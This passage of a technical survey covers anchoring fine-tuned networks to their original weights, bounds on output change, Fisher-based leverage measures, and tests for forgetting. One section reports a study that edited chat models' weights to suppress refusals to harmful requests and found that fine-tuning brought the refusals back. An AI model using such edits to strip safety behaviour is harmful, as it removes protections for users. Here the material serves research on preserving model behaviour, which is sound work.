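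Other results are less favourable to projection. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) compared the same two methods on seven tasks, three of which were also in the earlier comparison. L2-SP averaged 84.1 per cent and projection 83.6 per cent, against 81.9 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Gouk and colleagues found almost no difference when they repeated an earlier study's set-up, which included randomly cropped and flipped training images. They suspect that the test was too easy because some of its images overlapped with the pretraining data. Two of Li and Zhang's tasks, birds and dog breeds, have the same overlap.

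All these figures measure accuracy on the new task, so they show how well an anchor prevents overfitting. Gouk and colleagues also prove that limiting the distance limits the gap between training error and error on new examples of the same task, but they found every bound of this kind too loose to guarantee anything in practice. Neither study tested how well the networks still performed their original task. The argument for using projection to preserve old behaviour is that it guarantees the weights stay within a chosen radius of their starting values.

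### Different limits for different layers

A single radius can be too loose for some layers and too tight for others. Li and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet on seven tasks and measured how far each layer moved relative to its pretrained norm. The early layers, which detect general features such as edges, moved least and the last layers moved most, so a uniform radius restricted only the last layers.

They let the radius grow by a constant factor k from one layer to the next:

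R_i = R_1 × k^(i−1)

For large networks they applied this to four blocks of layers instead of individual layers, so only R_1 and k needed tuning. They searched R_1 from 0.05 to 10 and k from 1 to 5. Since the squared displacements of the layers add up, the whole network can move by at most the square root of the sum of the squared radii. This sum was smaller than with a uniform radius on six of the seven tasks, and for dog breeds it fell from 212 to 21.

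Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent, compared with 83.6 per cent for a uniform radius. The full method also corrects doubtful labels and gives less weight to high-loss examples, so the layer-wise limits may not account for the whole gain.

*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to robots, fine-tuning a model pretrained on images and text to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It builds on the selective method of Tian and colleagues, which pulls a layer back only when doing so would also reduce the loss. In that method, λ sets the size of the pull as a multiple of the layer's latest increase in displacement. If an update increases the displacement from 1.00 to 1.05, λ = 1 returns it to 1.00, λ = 0.5 to about 1.025, and λ = 2 to 0.95. This makes λ easier to interpret than an ordinary penalty strength, but it does not impose a fixed radius, because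 the displacement can still grow at every step that does not trigger the pull.

MAPS gives the first vision layers the largest λ and reduces it in equal steps to zero at the last language layer. Newly added parts, such as the one that outputs movements, have no pretrained weights, so the penalty does not apply to them. In one set of simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the robot succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 13.6 per cent with the same λ everywhere and 35.8 per cent with MAPS. Freezing one of the two vision components, which is the same as setting its radius to zero, did nearly as well, at 33.6 per cent.

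On another simulated benchmark, success on familiar tasks was 83 per cent without a penalty and fell to 51 per cent with a uniform λ of 3. When λ started at 3 and declined across the layers, success was 88 per cent. With a real robot arm, MAPS raised success from 40 to 72.5 per cent on familiar tasks and from 22.5 to 52.5 per cent on altered ones, over 40 trials of each kind. These gains are large, but they come from a small number of trials.

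A chat model may need a different pattern of limits across its layers. In image models, the early layers are the general ones, but the weights behind refusals may not be in the early layers of a language model. A limit that loosens toward the output could leave those weights almost unconstrained.

### Overshoot

A pull that is too strong makes training unstable. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, describe the problem for EWC under plain gradient descent. Ignoring the new task's gradient, each step changes a weight's displacement to

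δ ← (1 − αλF)δ

where F is the weight's Fisher entry. If αλF is 0.5, half of the displacement remains. If it is 1.5, the weight overshoots its reference and lands half as far away on the other side, and later steps bring it closer. Above 2 the displacement grows at every step. With αλF = 2.5, a displacement of 0.01 grows to 0.58 in ten steps.

The largest Fisher entry therefore limits λ for the whole network. A few entries are usually far larger than the rest, so a λ that is safe for them may be too small to hold moderately important weights in place. The problem gets worse over a series of tasks if the program keeps adding each new task's Fisher entries to the old ones.

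Maltoni and Lomonaco average the entries over the tasks instead, and cap every entry at a maximum F_max. They then recommend a λ of at most

λ_max = 1/(αF_max)

With F_max = 0.001 and α = 0.000025, the limit is 40 million. It is this large because the learning rate and the Fisher entries are so small. Their tuned settings slightly exceed the limit. A λ of 50 million in this case makes αλF 1.25 for the capped weights, and αλF was 1.6 in another experiment. The capped weights overshoot at each step but still converge because αλF stays below 2. In one network, only about one weight in a thousand had reached the cap after three batches of new categories.

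Changing the formula for the pull can also prevent overshoot. Dividing the displacement by 1 + αλF, instead of multiplying it by 1 − αλF, gives almost the same result when the pull is weak and never moves the weight past the reference when the pull is strong.

### Tuning λ in practice

Since the guarantees are loose, developers choose λ by experiment. They can use the step count and the learning rate to decide where to start. A decoupled pull removes a noticeable part of the displacement only if αλ times the number of steps is at least about 0.1, and it overshoots if αλ exceeds 1. With α = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, λ can range from about 0.1 to 10,000, which a developer can search in factors of ten. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces α times the number of steps.

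Gouk and colleagues, like Li and Zhang, used automated searches with 20 trials and kept the settings that worked best on held-out examples of the new task. When Gouk and colleagues varied the radius around its tuned value, accuracy fell if the radius was too small, because the network could not learn enough. A radius that was much too large reduced accuracy only a little, they suspect because the limited length of training already kept the weights from moving far.

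This way of choosing λ suits developers who want the best accuracy on the new task. Those who want to preserve old behaviour also need to test that behaviour, because a λ that allows serious forgetting can still give the best score on the new examples. They can then choose the weakest pull that passes this second test, which leaves the most freedom to learn. A first run without any pull gives a baseline for how much the behaviour changes and how far each layer's weights move.

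Maltoni and Lomonaco point out that a single accuracy figure can be hard to interpret, because a low score can mean either too little new learning or too much forgetting. They recommend a confusion matrix, a table of how the network classifies images from each category. A network that forgets assigns most images to the newest categories, whatever they show. If the penalty is too strong, the network fails to recognise the new categories. They inspect the matrix after every batch of new categories, because a penalty strength that works at first may be wrong later.

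They also plot the average change in each layer's weights after each batch. Without a pull, all the layers kept changing substantially. Under EWC, the changes shrank from batch to batch and occurred mostly in the last layers. One of their networks had almost no freedom left to learn after five or six of the nine batches. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data also affect the balance between learning and forgetting, so the strength of the pull is not the only cause of such problems.

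Some newer methods adjust the penalty strength automatically. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) treats the strength as another quantity to learn during training. In tests on answering questions about images, it started at zero, rose during training and then levelled off. The learned strength gave better accuracy than several fixed ones on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. The method still has a setting for how quickly the strength changes, but accuracy varied only slightly over a wide range of values.

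## Turning a bound on weights into a bound on outputs

A penalty, a decoupled pull or projection can keep a network's weights within some distance of their reference values. For a linear controller, a single multiplication converts this bound on the weights into a bound on how much the outputs can change. For a deep network, the worst-case output bound is usually too large to be useful, and the actual change depends heavily on the direction in which the weights moved.

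### From a linear controller to one layer

In the linear estimator, whose prediction is θ·u for an input vector u, a parameter change Δ changes the prediction by Δ·u, so

|change in output| ≤ |Δ| × |u|

In the scalar drift example, leakage kept the estimation error below about 2.8. With an input of 0.01, the resulting prediction error is at most about 0.028.

One layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a 2025 post from an AI company, gives the corresponding inequality:

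|(W + ΔW)x − Wx| ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × |x|

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. It never exceeds the layer's displacement (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes), so a bound on displacement still bounds the output.

The two norms can differ a lot, however. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a displacement of 1. If the weight changes are random, the spectral norm is about 1/32, and the output for a typical input of length 1 changes by about 1/64. If the changes are all aligned with one particular input of length 1, the output for that input changes by 1, about 64 times as much for the same displacement.

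### The worst case for many layers

In a deep network, each layer passes its altered output to the next layer, whose weights have also changed. Let s_l be the spectral norm of layer l and d_l that of its change. Suppose that the function between layers maps zero to zero and never enlarges differences, as is true of the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If e_l is the output error after layer l and h_l is that layer's original output, then

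e_l ≤ (s_l + d_l)e_(l−1) + d_l|h_(l−1)|

The first term is the error from earlier layers, stretched by the new weights. The second is the new error from this layer. Since |h_(l−1)| is at most s_1 × … × s_(l−1) × |x|, applying the inequality to all L layers gives

|change in output| ≤ s_1 × … × s_L × [(1 + d_1/s_1) × … × (1 + d_L/s_L) − 1] × |x|

The table gives the factor in square brackets when every layer changes by the same relative amount.

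| Relative change per layer | 2 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 3.6 | 20 |

The other factor, the product of the layer norms, can be far larger. If each of the 32 layers has a norm of 1.5, the product is about 430,000. If each has a norm of 2, the product is 4.3 billion. A change of 0.1 per cent per layer could then alter the output by up to 140 million times the length of the input.

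*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar bound on the change in output relative to the size of the original output. It has the same factor in brackets, with displacements in place of spectral norms. The multiplier is (κ²β/α)^L, where κ is an upper limit on how unevenly any matrix stretches different inputs, and α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which the function between layers can scale its input. If κ = 1 and α = β, the multiplier is 1 and the table gives the whole bound. If κ = 2 and α = β, the multiplier for 32 layers is about 10¹⁹. The theorem also requires every matrix to have full rank, meaning that it sends no input direction to zero, which is not always true in practice.

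To test the effect of depth, Bernstein and colleagues trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits. At ten points during training, they moved every layer by the same relative amount along its gradient. The loss of the 16-layer network grew almost exponentially with the size of the change, while that of the 2-layer network grew much more slowly. The exponential form of the bound therefore reflects real behaviour, even though its multiplier is often far too large.

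### Networks trained to have small bounds

Language models are transformers, which combine ordinary layers with attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no fixed number limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. A bound is possible if the inputs are limited in size. For token vectors of length at most 1, *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) bounds the effect of changing an attention head's weights by the sum of two terms, one for changes in which tokens the head attends to and one for changes in what it takes from them.

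Limiting a network's sensitivity to its inputs also helps limit its sensitivity to its weights, because when training alters an early layer, the later layers receive a different input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer can keep a small Lipschitz bound throughout training. They capped the norm of every weight matrix after each step, modified attention so that it had a bound, and replaced each layer's usual sum of input and output with a weighted average. The table shows their results for models with 145 million weights. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly, and activations are the numbers passed between layers.

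| Cap on each matrix's norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (per cent) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |

Keeping the bound small enough to be useful reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the standard model's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. That model's activations stayed small, so it was probably far less sensitive than its bound allows. The bound combines the worst cases of all the layers, and perhaps no real input triggers them all. Researchers have to rely on such upper bounds because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is too hard.

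Smaller networks can lose much less accuracy when the bound is kept low. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45 per cent, one with a bound of 15 and the other 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound also withstood larger deliberate distortions of the images. A transformer with two million weights, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60 per cent accuracy with a bound below 2.

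Newhouse and colleagues built on *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), which combines the norms of a network's layers into one measure of weight change. To first order, the output changes by no more than this measure. It is much better suited to bounding output changes than ordinary displacement, but the guarantee for transformers relies on activations of limited size, a condition Newhouse and colleagues had to relax to get good accuracy.

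Such bounds also depend on the optimizer. Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, limits the spectral norm of every update matrix. Newhouse and colleagues show that decoupled weight decay of strength λ then keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below 1/λ. By the same argument, a decoupled pull toward θ0 of strength λ keeps the spectral norm of each matrix's displacement from θ0 within the same bound. This is the matrix counterpart of the c/λ bound for single weights, and it uses the norm that limits a layer's output. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) proves a related result for other optimizers whose updates are clipped to a maximum spectral norm.

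Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* that weight decay is too weak to control weights over long training runs. They reset the spectral norm of each hidden matrix to a fixed value at every step. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, this kept activations at a constant size, while some grew to about 100 times that size under AdamW. The model also reached a lower loss than with AdamW or Muon, so strict limits on single layers need not hurt performance, although the product of the layers' norms can still be large in a deep network.

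All these guarantees hold only in a limited region of weight space. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) notes that a layer's bound requires its weights to stay inside a ball of known size. An anchor can keep them there, because a matrix that starts with norm s and changes by at most d ends with a norm of at most s + d.

### A local formula for small changes

For small weight changes, the KL divergence between the model's new and old predictions on a given text gives a much more accurate estimate than the worst-case bound.

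A language model assigns a score to every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Let p be the old probabilities and s_y the change in the score of token y. The new probability of y is p_y e^(s_y), divided by the average of e^s under p so that the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence of the new predictions from the old is therefore

KL = (average of s under the new probabilities) − log(average of e^s under the old ones)

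Let m and v be the mean and variance of s under the old probabilities. If s is small, the first term is about m + v and the second about m + v/2, so the KL divergence is about v/2.

For a small weight change Δ, the scores change in proportion to Δ. The log-probability of token y then changes by s_y − m, and the average square of this change is v. The Fisher information F is the matrix that gives this average square for any direction of change, so

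KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σ F_ij Δ_i Δ_j

where the sum runs over all pairs of weights, including each weight paired with itself. There is no first-order term because KL is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative. To apply the formula to a whole text, one averages F over its tokens.

The formula is inaccurate for large steps. In the earlier model, the single weight is the log-odds of answering yes. When the probability of yes is 99 per cent, the Fisher information is 0.0099. If training then lowers the log-odds by 5, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.12. The true value is 2.1, and the model now answers no 60 per cent of the time.

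A model's decision can change even when an accurately measured KL divergence is close to zero. Suppose a model gives 50.1 per cent probability to a token that begins a refusal and 49.9 per cent to one that begins an answer. If training swaps these probabilities, the KL divergence is 0.000008. With random sampling, the model refuses almost as often as before, but if the software always picks the most likely token, the model switches from refusing to answering.

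Small changes also add up over a long response. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K limits the change in the probability of any event to √(K/2). For a single token with K = 0.001, the limit is about 2 percentage points. Over a response of 200 tokens with the same average divergence, the total KL is 0.2 and the limit is 32 percentage points. This limit applies only if the average comes from responses that the new model writes. A KL value measured on ordinary customer letters does not limit how much responses to dangerous requests can change.

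### Measuring the effect of real updates

The Fisher matrix of a large model has too many entries to compute, but ΔᵀFΔ for one update requires only the changes in the model's scores along that direction. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, computed these changes for released language models with a Jacobian-vector product, which takes about as much computation as running the model three times. This method avoids rounding errors by differentiating the scores exactly instead of changing the weights slightly and subtracting. The main test text was about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and computer code.

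Shiromani divided the result for each update by the average result for random updates of the same size, applied to the same starting weights. This ratio is the update's leverage. An update with a leverage of 100 changes the model's predictions, as measured by KL to second order, 100 times as much as the average random update of the same size.

The main comparison covered Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, three model families with seven or eight billion weights. Their developers released checkpoints from successive training stages, so Shiromani could measure each stage's total change. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns from example responses, and in direct preference optimization (DPO) it learns to favour the better of two responses. In the reinforcement learning stages it learns from rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

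| Training stage | Updates measured | Relative displacement (per cent) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 2 | 37–38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 2 | 15–16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model | 5 | 0.06–0.15 | 388–1,508 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 3 | 0.07–0.11 | 410–665 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.04–0.14 | 378–22,570 |

The DPO updates differ greatly. Zephyr's had a relative displacement of 0.14 per cent and a leverage of 378, while Tülu-3's had a relative displacement of 0.08 per cent and a leverage of 22,570. A rule such as "keep the displacement below 0.1 per cent" would reject Zephyr's update and accept Tülu-3's, despite its much higher leverage.

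An update's total effect depends on both its leverage and the square of its displacement, so a high-leverage update can still have a small total effect. Olmo-3's SFT update moved the weights about 180 times as far as the DPO update that followed. If random updates had equal effects at both starting points, the formula would give the SFT update about 30 times the total KL of the DPO update, despite its much lower leverage.

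The formula is unreliable for an SFT update of this size. When Shiromani scaled the Olmo-3 SFT updates down, the formula held for only about the first 3 per cent of the distance on one text and 10 per cent on another. It held over the full length of most of the small DPO and reinforcement learning updates. The leverage of the SFT stage therefore describes only the initial effect of moving in the update's direction.

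Leverage also depends on the test text. One Olmo-3 update from reinforcement learning on mathematics had a leverage of 4,356 on a short mathematical text but 235 on Wikipedia articles. In the main text, 1 per cent of token positions accounted for 11 to 44 per cent of an update's total effect, so an update with a low average effect can still cause a large change at a few positions.

In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a random update with a relative displacement of 0.1 per cent produces a KL divergence of about 0.0001 per token. Shiromani's DPO runs on this model had a leverage of about 177 at that displacement, which puts their divergence at about 0.017 per token. Since KL grows with the square of distance, an anchor would need a radius about 13 times smaller to keep a DPO update to the random update's divergence.

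### Noise in pretraining

The low leverage of pretraining is surprising, because pretraining creates most of a model's abilities. Shiromani explains it with a simplified model of late training, in which the weights have nearly settled and fluctuate mostly because batches are chosen at random. Under plain gradient descent, these fluctuations end up equally large in all directions. Over a long enough period, the total change resembles a random change, with a leverage of 1.

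The measurements on prose fit this account fairly well. Within the main pretraining stage of Olmo-3, leverages on prose were between 0.6 and 1.5 over stretches of 30,000 to one million steps, and between 3.9 and 15 over stretches of 814 steps. On mathematics and code, even some long stretches had much higher leverages, up to 25, so pretraining was still changing the model systematically there.

As calculated earlier, an anchor that pulls for a long time reduces random drift far more than it reduces displacement from a steady push. If random drift during fine-tuning also has low leverage, the anchor mainly reduces displacement that has little effect on outputs. This is an inference, since the long stretches come from pretraining, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter.

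### Leverage falls as the weights move

The released updates differ in length as well as in type, so Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and DPO at three learning rates and measured leverage during training. On the main text, leverage fell as displacement grew in every run. In one SFT run, displacement grew from 0.024 to 0.13 per cent while leverage fell from 267 to 35. At a displacement of about 0.1 per cent, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. Much of the large gap between the released SFT and DPO updates may therefore reflect how far each stage moved the weights.

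In the SFT runs, leverage fell roughly as displacement to a power between −1.0 and −1.4. With an exponent of −1.3, KL divergence grows as displacement to the power 0.7 rather than as its square. If an anchored run follows the same curve, halving its displacement reduces the KL divergence by 38 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if leverage were constant. An anchor that starts weak and strengthens later would do little to limit the early movement, which changes the outputs most per unit of displacement.

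Leverage did not fall with distance under every method: it stayed roughly level in short reinforcement learning runs, and was flat or rising in DPO runs with a loss that averages over the length of each response. In Qwen2.5-7B, leverage fell with distance again, but at equal displacement SFT had four to six times the leverage it had in the smaller model. A radius that is safe for the smaller model could therefore be too large for the larger one.

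The training recipe also strongly affects leverage. Shiromani repeated a released DPO stage of the one-billion-weight model OLMo-2-1B twice, using the developers' published settings. Both runs matched the released model's displacement within 1 per cent and its leverage within 4 per cent. A simpler DPO recipe, started from the same weights, had five to six times less leverage at the same displacement. Most of the difference came from combining the length-averaged loss with large batches, and the choice of data accounted for about a factor of two.

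### Numerical precision

Leverage also depends on how the weights are stored. Many developers use bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. If the only copy of the weights is in bf16, rounding erases small updates, and a weight stops moving when it is more than roughly 256 to 512 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.000005, this affects weights larger than about 0.0026.

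In Shiromani's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B at that rate, about 90 per cent of the weights never moved, and at a tenth of that rate, 99 per cent never moved. Keeping a 32-bit master copy for the optimizer avoids this. At equal displacement, runs without a master copy had 1.8 to 7.3 times less leverage than runs with one. At a displacement of 0.2 per cent, for example, SFT had a leverage of about 7 without the copy and 32 with it. Anyone who sets a displacement limit from a bf16 experiment and then trains in 32-bit precision will underestimate the change in outputs.

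The same rounding can disable an anchor. A bf16 weight of 0.02 changes only if a step exceeds about 0.00006. With α = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, a decoupled pull on a weight that has moved by 0.01 is 0.0000001 per step, so it has no effect if the program applies it separately to a bf16 weight.

### What a diagonal penalty leaves out

The EWC penalty includes the diagonal terms F_ii Δ_i² but omits the terms for pairs of different weights. An artificial example shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights, and every entry of F is 1. Then ΔᵀFΔ is the square of the total change, while the diagonal form is the sum of the squared changes.

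| Movement of the 1,000 weights | Full form, ΔᵀFΔ | Diagonal form |
|---|---|---|
| All rise by 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Each moves by 0.001 in a random direction | 0.001 on average | 0.001 |
| Half rise by 0.001, half fall by 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

The EWC penalty is identical in all three rows. When all the weights move together, the full form and the KL divergence are both 1,000 times as large as estimated from the penalty. When half the weights rise and half fall, the output doesn't change.

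Shiromani measured this effect in real updates by randomly reversing the signs of their entries. Random signs make the terms for pairs of different weights cancel on average, which leaves the diagonal form. The full form was 3.0 to 3.5 times as large as the diagonal form for the two SFT updates, 489 to 9,844 times for the four DPO updates, and 264 to 1,226 times for the reinforcement learning updates in the table above.

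These ratios suggest that EWC would greatly underestimate the effect of a typical DPO update on the model's earlier predictions. A developer could compensate by raising λ, but the factor needed ranges from about 500 to 10,000 even among these four updates. A λ high enough for the most extreme update would penalize many harmless changes thousands of times too heavily.

This is an inference, because the developers did not train these models with EWC, and the penalty might have led training to different weights. The artificial example gives little reason to expect that it would. If a new task requires the sum of the weights to rise by 1, the EWC penalty is smallest when each weight rises by 0.001, which is the pattern in the first row. The modest ratio for SFT may not hold for shorter runs, since the two SFT updates moved the weights very far and leverage usually falls with distance.

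The missing terms for pairs of weights cannot explain the damage that Kirkpatrick and colleagues found when they added noise to weights that the Fisher information marked as irrelevant. Those terms cancel on average when the noise is random and independent. The local formula was probably inaccurate for noise of that size, or the estimated diagonal entries were wrong.

Shiromani also used the diagonal form to predict the damage from deleting parts of an update. In one test, Shiromani randomly deleted 90 per cent of the entries of a reinforcement learning update and multiplied the rest by ten. The predicted KL divergence from this change was 1.9 per cent of the update's own, and the measured value was 2.0 per cent. With only 1 per cent of the entries left, each multiplied by 100, the prediction was 21 per cent and the measured value was 22 per cent. The predictions failed for updates with larger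 predicted damage, including long SFT updates.

In the successful cases, deleting 90 per cent of the displacement's entries and enlarging the rest makes the displacement about 3.2 times larger but hardly changes the model's predictions. The size of the displacement can therefore be a poor guide to how much the outputs change.

Shiromani's method calculates the full form for a given update without storing F, so a developer can use it to check an anchored model after training. A penalty on KL divergence itself also includes the interactions between weights.

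### Sensitivity differs between models

Leverage compares updates to the same model, because it divides by the effect of random updates to that model. The effect of a random update also varies between models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The noise worsened predictions of ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained on more tokens.

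They found the same trend when they fine-tuned the models on mathematics, code and question answering, using a fixed learning rate to keep the size of the changes roughly equal. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the added sensitivity outweighed the benefits, and the fine-tuned models got worse overall. Keeping the weight changes small reduced the damage but limited what the models could learn.

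The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3 per cent worse on several tests than an earlier version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before tuning. Springer and colleagues found no reversal in an OLMo model with seven billion weights, pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A larger model might show the reversal only after more pretraining, or not at all.

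Shiromani's measurements of Pythia-1.4B, another language model, also show rising sensitivity. Random weight changes of equal relative size had 1.5 to 1.75 times as much effect at the end of pretraining as at about 70 per cent of the way through. If a developer moves an anchored fine-tuning recipe to a newer, longer-trained model, the old radius may therefore no longer be safe.

### Sensitivity to where the change is made

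Within a single model, it also matters which weights are trained. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) studied this for low-rank adaptation in *Not How Many, But Which*. They fixed one of its two small matrices, A, at random values and trained only a limited number of entries in the other, B. They chose these entries at random in some runs, and in others chose those with the largest average gradient or the highest diagonal Fisher values on a small sample of the new task.

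One experiment with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems compared how far the entries moved with how much the model's 25 most likely next tokens changed. Randomly chosen entries moved about as far as selected ones but left the predictions almost unchanged. The selected entries changed the predictions more for their size than ordinary low-rank adaptation did.

The choice of entries affected performance just as much. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems before training. Training 10,000 random entries raised this to 9.8 per cent, while training 10,000 selected entries raised it to 63 to 64 per cent, about the same as training both matrices in full. With SFT, however, random entries did almost as well as selected ones in most tests. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to the gradients, which point in a similar direction at every step of SFT but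 mostly cancel out in reinforcement learning.

The success of the diagonal Fisher values in this experiment counts in favour of EWC. They can identify influential weights even though they miss the combined effect of moving many weights. But Sehanobish and Lovering estimated these values on the new task, whereas EWC has to find the weights that support the old behaviour.

Between 70 and 98 per cent of the entries with the largest average gradients were in the first five layers. But the largest changes in predictions appeared in the later layers, because the effects of early changes built up through the network. A developer who measures displacement layer by layer could therefore see the largest weight changes in one part of a model and the largest behavioural changes in another.

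## Testing whether an anchored model's behaviour changed

Limiting how far a model's weights move doesn't guarantee that its outputs stay the same, so a developer who wants to keep an old behaviour has to test for it after training. The table lists five checks, roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What to measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Distance from the reference weights, overall and for each layer | Small movements that change the outputs a lot |
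| Output distribution | KL divergence from the reference model on old inputs | Inputs outside the sample, and rare changes hidden by the average |
| Named behaviours | How often the model refuses, keeps to a format, answers in the right language and so on | Any behaviour that nobody listed |
| Internal representations | Whether the model still encodes the information behind the old behaviour | Whether the model acts on that information |
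| Relearning | How much training brings a lost behaviour back | The reason why it comes back quickly or slowly |

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, ran a version of every check on the same small transformer. In one experiment they also anchored it to its pretrained weights.

### An artificial grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues generated their data from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the sequence's tokens. In the main experiment, each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the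 tokens to the first symbol. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

They trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token, for a million steps. They then deleted three of every symbol's six rules and fine-tuned the model for up to ten million steps on sequences generated by the remaining rules. The reduced grammar allows only about 344 million sequences, all of which the original grammar also allowed. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the fine-tuning data, but nothing in the data marked them as wrong.

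Researchers know every rule here, so they can test separately whether the model still uses a deleted rule when writing and whether it can still understand that rule when reading. In an ordinary language model, they rarely know exactly what information a behaviour depends on.

### Displacement

The model stopped writing with deleted rules after its weights had moved only slightly. The weights then kept moving for millions of steps, while the model's use of those rules stayed low. Measuring weight displacement alone would have given little warning of the main change in behaviour.

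Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found a different mismatch between weights and behaviour. They edited the weights of five chat models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, to suppress refusals. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions, about one in a thousand of which was answered with a refusal, and the rate rose to 61 per cent. Yet no fine-tuning run reversed more than 0.79 per cent of the edit. The maximum was in SOLAR-10.7B, which refused 60 per cent of the requests before the edit, 4 per cent after it and 62 per cent after fine-tuning.

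Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction about three times as much as along a random one, but almost all of this change was at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. The refusals must have returned through another mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. They measured only the matrices that contained the edit, and their measure would miss a reversal produced by several layers together. Even so, someone who checked whether the edit was intact would have wrongly concluded that refusals were still suppressed.

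### Outputs on old inputs

KL divergence on old inputs is a more direct measure of forgetting. Suppose the old predictions p match the true probabilities of the old data, and let q be the new predictions. The loss was −Σ p log p and is now −Σ p log q, so it has risen by

Σ p log(p/q)

This is the KL divergence weighted by the old probabilities. The earlier formula was weighted by the new ones, but the two agree for small changes. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore equates forgetting on a fully learned task with the average KL divergence on that task's inputs.

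The result depends on which old inputs the developer chooses. Luo and colleagues measured the loss on the last token of three kinds of sequence. When a sequence used only deleted rules, the loss rose as soon as the model stopped writing with those rules, and the forgetting was severe. When deleted rules appeared only in the context and the last token followed the remaining rules, the loss stayed close to the best possible value for much longer.

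Inputs from the new task are easier to obtain but are a less reliable guide to forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL divergence on the training data was associated with more forgetting on one data set, but often with less forgetting on another. Each comparison covered only six models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a moderate correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and data sets.

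Developers also need to know how much two training runs differ by chance. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, planned to treat two models as equivalent if their predictions were less than 0.03 apart in Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. But models with the same training history were at least 0.040 apart on average when only the random seed differed, so even they would have failed the equivalence test. A developer comparing two anchor strengths should first repeat one run with another seed. The prompts should also stay the same, because rewording them changed a single model's predictions by 0.191.

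### Rates of named behaviours

Luo and colleagues had the model generate 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint and worked out which rules it had used. At the start, half of these rules were absent from the fine-tuning data. This share fell quickly to near zero at all four levels, starting with the rules that produce the tokens and ending with the rule for the first symbol. The time this took at level ℓ, counting up from the tokens, was roughly proportional to 3^(ℓ/2), so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

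For a chat model, the list of behaviours has to be much longer. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 80 billion weights on legal data. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following rose by 0.4 and 0.7 per cent, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. Their list covers what a model can do, what it does by default (such as how willingly and at what length it answers) and how reliably it carries out instructions. It draws on 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 examples.

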